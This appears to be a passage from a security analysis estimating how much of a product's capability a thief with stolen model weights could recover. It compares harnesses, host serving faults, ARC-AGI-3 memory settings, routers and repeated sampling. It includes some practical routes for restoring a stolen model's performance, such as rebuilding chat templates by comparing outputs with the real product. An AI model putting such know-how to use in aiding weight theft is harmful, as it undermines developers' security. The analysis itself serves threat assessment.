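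AgencyBench's tasks also differed from METR's. Its agents had to build games and websites, write research reports and fix code over hours of work. If the result met less than 60% of the criteria, Claude Sonnet 4 played the user and told the agent which criteria it had missed and why, and the agent could try again. Products such as Claude Code should do well with that kind of feedback, whereas METR's agents had no user to give them any. Claude Sonnet 4 also graded much of the work, and may have scored another Claude model higher for its style. Such a bias wouldn't easily explain why Opus 4.5 scored so much higher in one kit than in another, though, because the judge was the same each time.

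Finally, the baselines differ. METR had used its harnesses for many models and chose the better one for each. The researchers' harness in AgencyBench gave Kimi K2 Thinking its best score and GPT-5.2 nearly its best, so it was clearly usable, but it may have suited Opus 4.5 badly. METR's result therefore seems the better guide to the performance a competent thief could get on well-defined technical tasks. AgencyBench suggests that a thief who used the first available harness could lose over a quarter of the score on work closer to what customers do. Anthropic distributes the kit to outside developers, so a thief wouldn't have to use the weaker alternatives.

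### Models in Cursor's harness

Cursor's report has some evidence on the models METR didn't test. Cursor ran other companies' models in its own harness and listed the results beside the scores their developers published. The results include Terminal-Bench, which consists of tasks that an agent does through a command line, and SWE-bench Multilingual, which consists of bug fixes in several programming languages.

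| Model and test | Cursor's harness | Developer's score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Terminal-Bench | 60.5 | 62.2 | 97% |
| GPT-5.4, Terminal-Bench | 66.5 | 75.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Terminal-Bench | 64.8 | 77.3 | 84% |
| GLM-5, Terminal-Bench | 59.6 | 56.2 | 106% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SWE-bench Multilingual | 75.8 | 77.8 | 97% |
| GLM-5, SWE-bench Multilingual | 66.9 | 73.3 | 91% |
| Kimi K2.5, SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 89% |

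GPT-5.3-Codex has the largest loss, as we would expect of a model trained for a different harness. But part of the loss comes from OpenAI's safety filters, which refused three of its tasks and five of GPT-5.4's. Cursor counted those refusals as failures. If Cursor used the 89-task edition of Terminal-Bench, they lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score by up to 3.4 points and GPT-5.4's by up to 5.6. Subtracting those maximums leaves gaps of about 9 and 3 points.

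The remaining 9 points are weak evidence of a poor fit. Developers may have used different reasoning settings or time limits, and Cursor sells a competing model. For Anthropic's models on Terminal-Bench, Cursor listed the official leaderboard's results for Claude Code instead of using its own harness. Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% there, while Anthropic reports 65.4%. So a 7-point gap can appear even when the lower score comes from the developer's own product.

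An outsider can also address a poor fit by training the model in its own harness. Cursor made Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, further on code and then in Cursor's harness. This raised the model's score on SWE-bench Multilingual in that harness from 65.1% to 73.7%. But Moonshot reports 73.0% for the original model in its own set-up, so much of the gain on this test may have come from adapting the model to an unfamiliar harness. The score on Cursor's private benchmark rose far more, from 36.0% to 61.3%, though there is no score from Moonshot to compare it with.

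Cursor later used the same recipe on the same weights to make Composer 2.5. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the result ranked third on an index of coding agents from the testing company Artificial Analysis. A thief with enough computing power could therefore adapt a stolen model to a new harness, as well as adapting the harness to the model. Cursor used data centres in several regions for its training run, but a thief who only wanted to restore the model's original ability might need much less computing power.

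### The same weights on other companies' servers

The models discussed so far ran on servers configured to run them properly, usually the developer's own. A thief would have to set up such servers too. The closest public parallel is the work of hosts, companies that download open-weight models and sell access to them.

A host has to get several small details right, including the chat template and the tool-call parser. The chat template turns a chat's messages into the single sequence of tokens that the model reads, with markers for who is speaking and where each turn begins. If it differs from the template used in training, the model gets input in a format it wasn't trained on. The tool-call parser finds tool calls in the model's reply and passes them to the harness, so if it fails, even valid tool calls don't run.

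Moonshot AI publishes a test of 4,000 requests to check how hosts handle tool calls by its earlier model Kimi K2. On Moonshot's own servers, the model made 1,286 valid calls and no invalid ones. An engineer ran the test with vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, and got 218 valid calls, 17% of Moonshot's number. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* explains what went wrong.

The main fault was that the prompt didn't end with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model continued the text and often made no tool call. Kimi's template could add the marker, but it didn't explicitly list the option to do so, and vLLM ignored unlisted options for security reasons.

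Another fault affected conversations with earlier tool calls. The message next to such a call is often empty, and vLLM converted the empty text into a small data structure. The template was written for plain text, so it printed the structure's code into the prompt.

The last fault was in the parser. Kimi K2 normally labels its tool calls in a form such as functions.search:2, but it sometimes wrote just search:2 when earlier labels in the conversation had that form. The parser then crashed and discarded the call. Moonshot's servers avoid the problem by correcting the old labels before passing the conversation to the model.

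Moonshot's engineers fixed the template, and the engineer proposed changes to vLLM. The number of valid calls rose to roughly 1,000, or over three quarters of the official figure, while about 320 calls were still invalid. The model sometimes used tools that had appeared earlier in the conversation but were missing from the current request. Moonshot's servers have a component called the Enforcer that makes this impossible. If A is the set of tokens that could continue a permitted tool call, it replaces the model's probabilities p with

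p′(x) = p(x) / Σ p(y), summed over y in A, for x in A, and p′(x) = 0 for all other tokens.

vLLM didn't yet have this for Kimi K2. So the weights alone, with a correct template, still fell well short of the official service on this test. The missing part was an ordinary piece of engineering and no secret about the model.

How long such repairs take depends on the fault. The template needed only small changes, and vLLM's engineer praises Moonshot's team for making them quickly. The host Groq told a customer on its support forum, in the thread *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*, that it was working on constrained decoding, the method behind the Enforcer, and hoped to have it in the next couple of months.

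### How much hosts differ

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had similar problems after its release in August 2025. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports that Artificial Analysis found the biggest differences between hosts on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* (ndurner) reports that Amazon's Bedrock service scored 10 points below the best host on AIME, 6.3 below on graduate-level science questions and 4.9 below on following instructions, with a different host scoring best on each test. The results later improved, so at least part of the gap came from faults that hosts could fix.

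The research organisation Epoch AI found a plausible cause of this sort in its own tests. gpt-oss-120b can reason at low, medium or high effort, but Bedrock didn't receive that setting correctly through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, so all three settings performed the same. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* concludes that for open-weight models the choice of host affects scores more than anything else.

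The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that when Epoch AI tested GLM-4.6 at 15 hosts, scores on the science questions ranged from about 80% to below 40%. The gap overstates any loss in the model's ability, because Epoch counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after three retries, and many failed because a host limited the number of requests or cut answers short. A thief with a private copy wouldn't have to compete with other customers for server time. Hosts also did worse with GLM-4.6 than with the older Qwen3, which fits Epoch's observation that new models come with bugs that hosts fix over time.

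Results from 2026 still show differences, though often smaller ones. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared inference engines, the programs such as vLLM that run a model's calculations. Changing the engine alone often moved accuracy by several percentage points. But no engine was best throughout, and the models ranked in the same order in 19 out of 20 comparisons, so the differences look more like noise than a consistent loss.

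Hosts also cut costs in ways a thief might not need to. Storing the weights at lower numerical precision saves memory but can make a model less accurate. In *Token Arena*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) compared 19 versions of gpt-oss-120b from different hosts and found that those sold as faster or lower-precision scored 9 points lower on AIME. That figure may be unreliable, because the paper gives the full range of AIME scores as 9.5 points in one place and 12.5 in another, and its best score, 51%, looks too low for this model. Hosts can also save memory by offering shorter context windows. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that context windows and speed varied between hosts, while prices were mostly the same.

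Moonshot was still finding problems when it released Kimi K2.6 in 2026. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the strange scores that users reported to wrong decoding settings. The most important setting is the temperature T, which controls how random the output is. The probability of choosing token i is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where zᵢ is the model's raw score for that token, so a higher temperature makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often. Moonshot now enforces a temperature of 1.0 on its own servers when the model reasons before it answers. It also checks that the user's software sends the model's earlier reasoning back, because retained reasoning can affect later steps.

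Even after that, Moonshot found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts, so it published a set of tests. For example, a long mathematics test catches faults that don't show up in short answers, and another test checks tool calls. The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, which is a small expense for anyone able to run the model. Moonshot also helps the developers of vLLM and similar programs fix faults, and lets hosts try new models before release.

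A thief wouldn't get that help, and would start with less than these hosts did. Moonshot publishes Kimi's chat template, recommended settings and tool-call format, whereas a private model's template may be in a file that the thief didn't take. But the thief could buy access to the real product and send the same requests to both, much as vLLM's engineer used Moonshot's results to find the faults. Comparing the outputs would show whether each attempt to reconstruct the template had brought the stolen copy closer to the original, although it wouldn't reveal the hidden markers directly.

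## Why did the same model score 63% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3?

The two scores come from harnesses that preserved different amounts of the model's earlier work. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes AI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses on the same set of puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with a minimal harness and 99.9% with one that kept the model's private reasoning between steps and summarized long histories.

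OpenAI uses both features in ChatGPT and Codex, and neither is in the weights. A thief who ran Astra in the minimal harness would have a recovered share of about 63% at best, and 18% at low reasoning effort. But the thief could add the missing features, because they are simple and OpenAI has described them publicly.

### The games and the Standard harness

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes games played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The agent can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to work out both by experimenting. In one game, rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the agent's previous path, and the agent has to plan its runs so that ghosts hold switches open. Later levels of a game build on what the agent learned in earlier ones, so an agent that loses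 track of its first discoveries will struggle.

The score for each level depends on how many actions the agent used (a) and how many a typical successful human tester used (h):

S = (h/a)², capped slightly above 1

A level the agent doesn't finish scores zero, and later levels count for more. An agent that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1% for that level, and ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the human number. Repeating an experiment because its result is no longer in the context can therefore lower the score considerably.

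ARC Prize built 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for its competition. Both of Astra's scores are for the semi-private set.

The minimal harness, which ARC Prize calls the Standard harness, gives the model no tools. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, its code is public and a structured reply contains exactly one action. The system prompt tells the model that its entire reply will carry over to the next turn, so it can leave itself notes, but private reasoning isn't part of the reply. ARC Prize wanted the same interface for every company's models and argued that a future general intelligence shouldn't need special software for each new task. The Standard harness is sensible for comparing models, but its scores are a poor estimate of what a product can do.

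### What the model loses between moves

OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% on the official leaderboard. OpenAI investigated why, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the low score to two features of the harness.

The first was that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Suppose the model works out that clicking a yellow block rotates a blue one, and plans five moves on that basis. It outputs the first move with a brief note. On the next turn it gets the new board, the record of past moves and the note, but not the analysis or the rest of the plan, unless the note included them. Without them, the model has to interpret the game again before each move, which takes more tokens and may lead to a different plan.

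The second was rolling truncation. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages. One board takes at least 4,096 characters as text, so no more than 42 boards fit, and fewer in games with animations. The agent loses the boards from its early experiments first, and these often show what the controls do. OpenAI adds that the model then spends much of the game with a nearly full context window, which can slightly impair its performance.

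Write b for a board, r for private reasoning, n for a note and a for an action. At step t, the model reads

- in the official harness: the last 175,000 characters of b₁ n₁ a₁ b₂ n₂ a₂ … bₜ
- with both repairs: s, followed by bⱼ rⱼ nⱼ aⱼ … bₜ

where s is a summary of everything before step j. Retained reasoning puts the r terms back, so the model can continue a plan instead of making a new one. Compaction adds s, which might record in a sentence what a control does and so replace the dozens of boards that established it. A summary can still leave out something that turns out to matter later, but truncation loses the old material regardless of its importance.

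With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. Under the official harness, the model therefore got 35% of the score it reached with both settings on. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the same games. OpenAI reports the gain for the two settings together, so the contribution of each is unclear.

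OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but its explanation is plausible, partly because it trains its models with their reasoning retained. Discarding that reasoning during a test creates a mismatch with training, and similar mismatches hurt models in unfamiliar harnesses. ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet also largely accepted the change. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but approved general settings available to all API customers, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

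### ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra

For Astra, ARC Prize added a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses a developer's own features for managing context, in this case retained reasoning and compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Recovered share | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 64% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
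| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 60% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 55% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 39% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 18% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 36% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The familiar comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% uses scores from two different effort levels. This hardly affects the result, since the recovered share is 64% when both harnesses run at maximum effort. Raising effort from low to maximum added 45 points to Astra's score in the Standard harness but less than one point in the Provider Adapter. Thinking longer before each move probably makes up for some of the lost memory, because the model can reconstruct more of its earlier analysis. Even at maximum effort, Astra was still about 36 points short in the Standard harness.

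The last row oddly shows Astra scoring twice as high in the Standard harness without private reasoning as it did at low effort. One likely explanation is that without private reasoning, it did its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at low effort it did some of that thinking in private reasoning, which the harness discards. Chance may also have contributed, since ARC Prize's testing policy is not to average over several runs and each figure therefore probably comes from just one.

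If the setting really turns private reasoning off, that row also shows that retained reasoning can't explain the whole gap. The model would have had little or no reasoning to retain, yet the Provider Adapter added more than 61 points. Most of that gain would have to come from better handling of the visible history, including compaction.

The Provider Adapter, the better harness, was also cheaper at every effort level, by 34% at maximum effort and 60% at medium. It used 49% fewer tokens across the 167 combinations of game and effort level, including public games, that Astra solved in both harnesses. ARC Prize also found that runs with the adapter were about 3.66 times faster overall.

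Astra probably lost most of its missing points in the Standard harness on levels it never finished. ARC Prize observed that frontier models tend to be all-or-nothing on these games. Once they understand a game's mechanics, they generally play about as efficiently as people. A ratio of scores can still exaggerate a difference in ability, because the scoring squares efficiency. A model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would score about 63%.

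The weights still matter a great deal. In the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. A thief who stole Astra's weights would get that improvement even without the better harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness.

### A searchable log instead of a summary

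Repairs other than OpenAI's also work. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Duke University, tested a simpler form of memory. Its harness adds every board, action and outcome to a text file, along with the agent's summarized plan, so there is no need to choose in advance what to remember. The agent searches the file with ordinary commands or Python, and can find the moment when its score changed without rereading the whole game. The prompt is only about 30 lines long.

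On the 25 public games, with at most 500 actions per game, GPT-5.5 averaged 24.0% with the coding agent alone and 41.2% when the same agent also had the log. Across three frontier models, the log added between 15.7 and 21.0 points. This is a cleaner test of memory than most, since both versions could run code and save their own notes.

Shrinking the context window had little effect on the agent with the log. When Fox and colleagues made Codex compact GPT-5.5's history at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, that agent's score went from 41.2% to 44.3%, which is within the margin of error. The agent without the log scored worse as the limit fell. The log evidently held what the agent needed, so the context window only had to hold the part in use.

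Being able to run code raised GPT-5.5's score more than being able to write notes. With the log and read-only file access, the model scored 23.1%. Text search raised that to 27.2% and Python to 38.3%, while tools for writing and editing files added 2.9 points. In one maze-like game, the agent wrote a simulator and used it to search for routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five attempts, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log.

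Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did much better than GPT-5.5. It averaged 94.6% on a single run with a budget of 2,000 actions per game, and the run cost about $1,500 in total.

### Strands and NVIDIA with Claude Opus 5

*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes an outside test of Claude Opus 5 using PRO-LONG's method and Strands Agents, an open-source kit for building agents. The agent could run commands, search text and edit files, and it wrote 734 scripts over 25 games. Strands compares its claimed 99.95% with the 30.16% that ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists as the model's verified score.

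ARC Prize's 30.16% is about 30% of Strands' 99.9%, but that ratio doesn't measure how much of the system's performance a thief would get from the weights, because the two tests differed. Strands ran 25 games, the number in the public set, while ARC Prize's score is for the semi-private set. Strands also gave the model code tools, which the Standard harness doesn't allow. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at high reasoning effort because it had little time. It hasn't listed the Strands score as verified.

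It is unclear which way the difference in games distorts the comparison. The foundation's paper describes the public games as materially easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize's testing policy now describes the public set as harder than the semi-private one. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the leaderboard, which fits the paper's description better.

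Another weakness of the public games is that anyone can study them. To show this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human solutions. Even an honest developer can end up fitting a harness to these 25 games, and a model trained after their release may have seen them. In ARC Prize's early tests, a harness from Duke raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize also describes a competition entrant who found that results on the public games predicted leaderboard results poorly.

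NVIDIA scored 100% on the public set with the same model, using its agent system, AVO. AVO keeps a persistent memory and has a supervisor that redirects the main agent when it gets stuck. NVIDIA warns against crediting AVO with the difference between this score and ARC Prize's 30%, because the reasoning setting and test conditions also differed.

VISTA, another research harness, is a more useful comparison because it ran Opus 5 through Anthropic's own Claude Code. VISTA and NVIDIA's AVO both finished all 183 public levels, VISTA in 7,542 actions and AVO in 6,624. So AVO, which has its own execution loop, did at least as well as a system built on the developer's product. This wasn't a controlled experiment, though, and because both systems finished every level, their results differed only in the number of actions.

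### What a thief would have to rebuild

A thief can retain the model's reasoning more easily than a customer can, because OpenAI gives customers the full reasoning only in encrypted form. A thief who runs the weights generates the reasoning as readable tokens on their own machine and only has to leave them in the context, in the format used in training. It may take some work to reconstruct that format, as it did for hosts of Kimi K2.

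Compaction takes slightly more work, and a summary method written by outsiders might work less well than the one that OpenAI has trained some of its models on. No public test seems to have run Astra with both retained reasoning and an outsider's summary method, so the size of any loss is unknown.

If homemade compaction worked badly, a thief could use a log instead. Fox and colleagues have published their code, and so has Strands. The code excerpt in Strands' post appears to start a new agent for each batch of moves, with the log and saved files as its memory. If so, Opus 5 finished every public level without carrying private reasoning from one batch to the next. This suggests that a log and saved files can replace retained reasoning, at least for an agent that can run code.

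The greater danger for a thief may be failing to notice that something is missing. ARC Prize knew its benchmark well and had discussed compaction with OpenAI at length, but GPT-5.6 Sol still lost most of its score in ARC Prize's harness. OpenAI was also puzzled at first, and said that generic harnesses had caused surprisingly low scores on public benchmarks before. An agent without its earlier reasoning seems less capable but doesn't crash or show an error, so a thief could easily blame the model. This mistake is easy to avoid now that OpenAI has published the explanation, but similar ones might show up only in a comparison with the real product.

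With these repairs, a thief who stole Astra could probably get close to its full score on these games. The 63% and 18% are better understood as the result of using the wrong harness.

### Beyond closed games

ARC-AGI-3 is close to a worst case for an agent with poor memory. The rules are new, so the weights contain no ready answer, and the agent learns almost everything from its own earlier moves. The games are also deterministic (the same action in the same state always has the same effect), so a rule stays useful once the agent discovers it. ARC Prize cautions that the games' fixed mechanics and goals don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

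In programming, more of an agent's progress usually remains outside the conversation. If an agent forgets why it changed a file, it can reread the file and run the tests again. Most coding harnesses also keep the visible history by default. This may be why strong models scored almost the same across several generic harnesses on the repaired SWE-bench Pro, while Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness.

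Fox and colleagues also tested their log on NetHack, a dungeon game with far more variety, in which one attempt can take over 10,000 actions and death is permanent. Each agent played five attempts in a row from the same random seed, and the log carried over between them. GPT-5.6's best scores averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it, while those of the open-weight Kimi K3 averaged 11.3% with it and 5.1% without. On the first attempt, with no earlier history to search, the log made only a modest difference.

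Memory also roughly doubled the scores in a messier game, but they remained far from perfect. The Kimi K3 result is the closest to the situation of a thief with stolen weights, because anyone can download that model and the harness was mini-SWE-agent, which has about 200 lines of code.

NVIDIA had earlier used AVO to speed up programs that run on its processors. The agent worked for seven days, tried more than 500 approaches and produced a program up to 10.5% faster than a leading alternative. This shows that a harness with persistent memory can support long technical projects, but without a comparison to the same harness with no memory, we can't tell how much the memory contributed.

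High scores on the games also don't necessarily mean better work elsewhere. The Next Web reports that Astra in Codex scored 67 on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, level with Claude Opus 5, even though Opus 5's score on the games was about half of Astra's best in the Standard harness. So a thief would probably lose much less from poor memory in ordinary programming than these games suggest. The loss could still be large in a long investigation whose findings exist only in the agent's own history, such as tracing an intermittent fault through a system that keeps few records.

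## What do routers, helper models and repeated sampling add?

Many AI products call several models, or run one model many times and keep the best answer. A thief who has that model's weights needs only computing time for the extra runs. Additional models are harder to replace, because each has its own weights.

### The GPT-5 router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model that answered most questions (gpt-5-main), a reasoning model for harder ones (gpt-5-thinking) and a router that chose between them. The router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals including when users switched models by hand, which answers they preferred and measured correctness. Once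 a user reached a usage limit, a smaller "mini" version of each model took over.

The saving from a router is easy to work out. If a share f of requests goes to a model that costs 1/r as much per request, the bill as a fraction of sending everything to the large model is

(1 − f) + f/r

If a router sends 80% of requests to a model that costs a tenth as much per request, the bill falls to 28% (0.2 + 0.08) of what it would be with the large model alone. A thief who ran the large model for everything would use about 3.6 times as much computing on the same requests. Zaharia and colleagues cite FrugalGPT, a research system that used routing to cut costs by up to 90% while matching the quality of the best model.

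Routing to a weaker model usually lowers quality somewhat. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking got 55% right without web access and gpt-5-main got 46%. A router that sent a random 80% of these questions to gpt-5-main would average about 48%, so a thief with gpt-5-thinking alone would have a recovered share of 115%. A good router does better than a random one, but it can beat the stronger model only by sending the weaker one questions that it answers better. This does happen when models have different strengths, and FrugalGPT outperformed the best single model by up to 4% at the same cost. Routing between a fast and a slow model from the same family, though, mainly saves time and money.

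Which model the thief took matters much more. A thief with gpt-5-main would get 84% of gpt-5-thinking's score on SimpleQA, while a thief with gpt-5-thinking-mini, which answered 22% of the questions correctly, would get only 40% of that score.

### How ChatGPT chooses models now

The router was unpopular at first. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reported the complaints within a week of the launch. In December, OpenAI dropped automatic switching to its reasoning model for free users and subscribers to the low-cost Go plan. Their questions then went to GPT-5.2 Instant by default, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The router had apparently made these users more expensive for OpenAI to serve, because it sent some of their questions to a more expensive model than the default.

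Paying customers kept automatic switching for longer. During the GPT-5.5 period, it was a setting they could turn off. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) that one model would produce both quick answers and deeper reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers. These subscribers now set the amount of thinking with a slider. OpenAI had said in the GPT-5 system card that it planned to merge the two abilities into a single model.

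ChatGPT still makes some choices automatically. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, asking a quick model to "think harder" no longer changes the thinking level on Plus and Pro, but ChatGPT can still switch for safety. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* describes a setting that adds reasoning automatically, while *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* says such switching is limited mainly to workspaces set up for medical questions. ChatGPT may also fall back to another model when a customer reaches a usage limit.

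These changes favour the thief, since one set of weights now covers more of the product. When a customer selects GPT-6, OpenAI uses GPT-6 Sol for every thinking level except Pro, which runs on GPT-6 Astra. A thief with Sol's weights would therefore have the ordinary chat model but not the strongest option. But a single name can cover more than one version. In August, OpenAI tuned GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chat and left the version in Codex unchanged, so a thief who took the chat version might not have the one programmers use.

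### Several attempts and a checker

Running the same model several times can raise its score, provided that something can tell good answers from bad ones. For a program, this checker might be a set of tests. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attempts are independent and the checker never makes a mistake. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is then

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

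With p = 0.3 and k = 4, the chance of at least one correct answer is 76%. Zaharia and colleagues used a similar example to argue for building systems around models. Tripling the training budget of a hypothetical model that solves 30% of coding-contest problems might raise its score to 35%, while sampling several solutions and testing each one might raise it to 80%. Google's AlphaCode 2 used this approach on a much larger scale, generating up to a million candidate programs for one problem.

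In practice, attempts by the same model are rarely independent, because they share its blind spots. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each problem in one half of a test and no chance of solving the rest. Its average is still 30%, but with four attempts it would solve ½ × (1 − 0.4⁴), or 49%, of the problems at least once, instead of the 76% expected if attempts were independent, and more attempts could not raise that above 50%.

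A faulty checker also limits the gain. Imagine one that accepts every correct answer but also accepts a fifth of the wrong ones, and a system that returns the first answer to pass. With unlimited attempts, the chance that the returned answer is correct is

p / (p + 0.2(1 − p))

For p = 0.3 this is 68%, and with only four attempts the chance of success is 61%. The checker's errors do far more damage on hard problems. If the model succeeds on 1% of attempts, a perfect checker would eventually find a correct answer, but with this checker the returned answer is correct only 5% of the time.

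Systems without a checker can instead use the most common answer from several attempts. Google did something like this when it reported Gemini's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. It ran the model 32 times per question and used the most common answer if enough attempts agreed. Voting helps when a model's wrong answers vary, but it fails when most attempts produce the same wrong answer.

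A thief can do all of this with the stolen model, and for programming the checkers are often ordinary tests that anyone can run. OpenAI sold this kind of repeated computation as a premium feature. The "pro" version of GPT-5 was gpt-5-thinking set to use extra computing in parallel, so the weights were the same. A thief would still have to find a good way to combine the parallel results.

### Johan Land's system for ARC-AGI-2

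ARC-AGI-2 is an ARC Prize test that predates the games in ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and gets two guesses at applying it to a new grid. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that scored 72.9% on the semi-private set, the highest verified score when ARC Prize announced it in February 2026.

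OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produces 21 of the system's 29 candidate answers, Google's Gemini 3 produces seven and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 produces one. Some candidates come from reading the puzzle as text, and others from a picture of it or from writing a program. If several early candidates agree, the system stops there to save money. Otherwise it generates the rest. Three more GPT-5.2 calls then act as judges. Each reads the reasoning behind all the candidates together and picks two answers, and a points system combines their choices.

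If the candidates were independent and the judges perfect, 29 attempts would solve practically every puzzle even at a 30% success rate per attempt, but Land's system missed 27% of them. The models tended to settle on the same wrong rule for the hardest puzzles, and on one public puzzle all 29 candidates failed. Land therefore designed the judges so that they could choose a minority answer. On the public puzzles, they got seven more of the 167 grids right than a majority vote would have.

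The leaderboard at the time gives some idea of how much extra computing can buy without Land's design.

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.40 |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 43.3% | $1.39 |
| GPT-5.2, extra-high effort | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, high effort | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in a harness by the company Poetiq | 54.0% | $30.57 |
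| Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 |

Land's system scored 20 points higher than the best result for GPT-5.2 alone, at about 20 times the cost. Failed calls raised that cost. In Land's own run on the public puzzles, 84% of the requests to GPT-5.2 failed because of rate limits, timeouts and server errors, and the official run probably had similar problems.

I think extra computing explains only part of the gain. GPT-5.2 Pro presumably uses parallel computing, as the earlier "pro" version did. At the same effort level, it cost 11 times as much as plain GPT-5.2 and scored 11 points higher. Land's system cost two and a half times as much as GPT-5.2 Pro and scored almost 19 points higher. Poetiq's system cost nearly as much as Land's and scored far lower, although it used a different model.

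In this design, the choice of judge seems to matter less than the variety of candidates. Seven grids are only about 4% of the public set, so a majority vote over the same candidates would have kept most of the advantage over GPT-5.2 alone. Variety helped on several grids where only pictures led to correct candidates. But its effect is hard to separate completely from that of extra computing, since each additional kind of attempt takes more computing.

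Tuning to familiar puzzles probably contributed little. Land adjusted the system using the public set, where it scored 76.1%, only about three points more than on puzzles it had never seen. Part of that difference may be because the models couldn't run and correct their code as they went in the official run.

How much of this a thief could reproduce depends on the stolen model. Land has published the code. A thief with GPT-5.2's weights would have the model that produced most of the candidates and did all the judging, and could use open-weight models for the rest. Mixing in judges from other companies made Land's results worse. A thief with Opus 4.5's weights would be in a weaker position, because that model scored 37.6% alone and supplied one candidate in 29.

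Such systems can also lose their advantage quickly. Land reports that newer single models had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost, and expects the gap to keep narrowing for any system whose design stays fixed.

### Google's AI co-mathematician

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system for mathematical research. A coordinating agent divides a project into parallel lines of work. Each line has its own coordinator, which can call agents to search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. Reviewer agents check the results.

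Epoch AI tested the system on the original version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems written by professional mathematicians. The system solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is based on, had scored 19%. The model alone would therefore keep 40% of the system's score, a larger loss than for GPT-5.2 without Land's system. Epoch entered the problems itself, and Google's developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them during the test.

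The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the design from that of extra computing, though. Epoch's usual harness gives a model a Python interpreter and a strict token limit, while the co-mathematician had its own tools, up to 48 hours per problem and no token limit. A model with a 19% chance of solving each problem would reach 47% with three independent attempts and a perfect checker, so the size of the gain alone doesn't prove that the design is clever. But Gemini 3.1 Pro probably had almost no chance on many of these problems, and the system gets no feedback during the test on whether an answer is correct, so simple repetition would likely have achieved much less.

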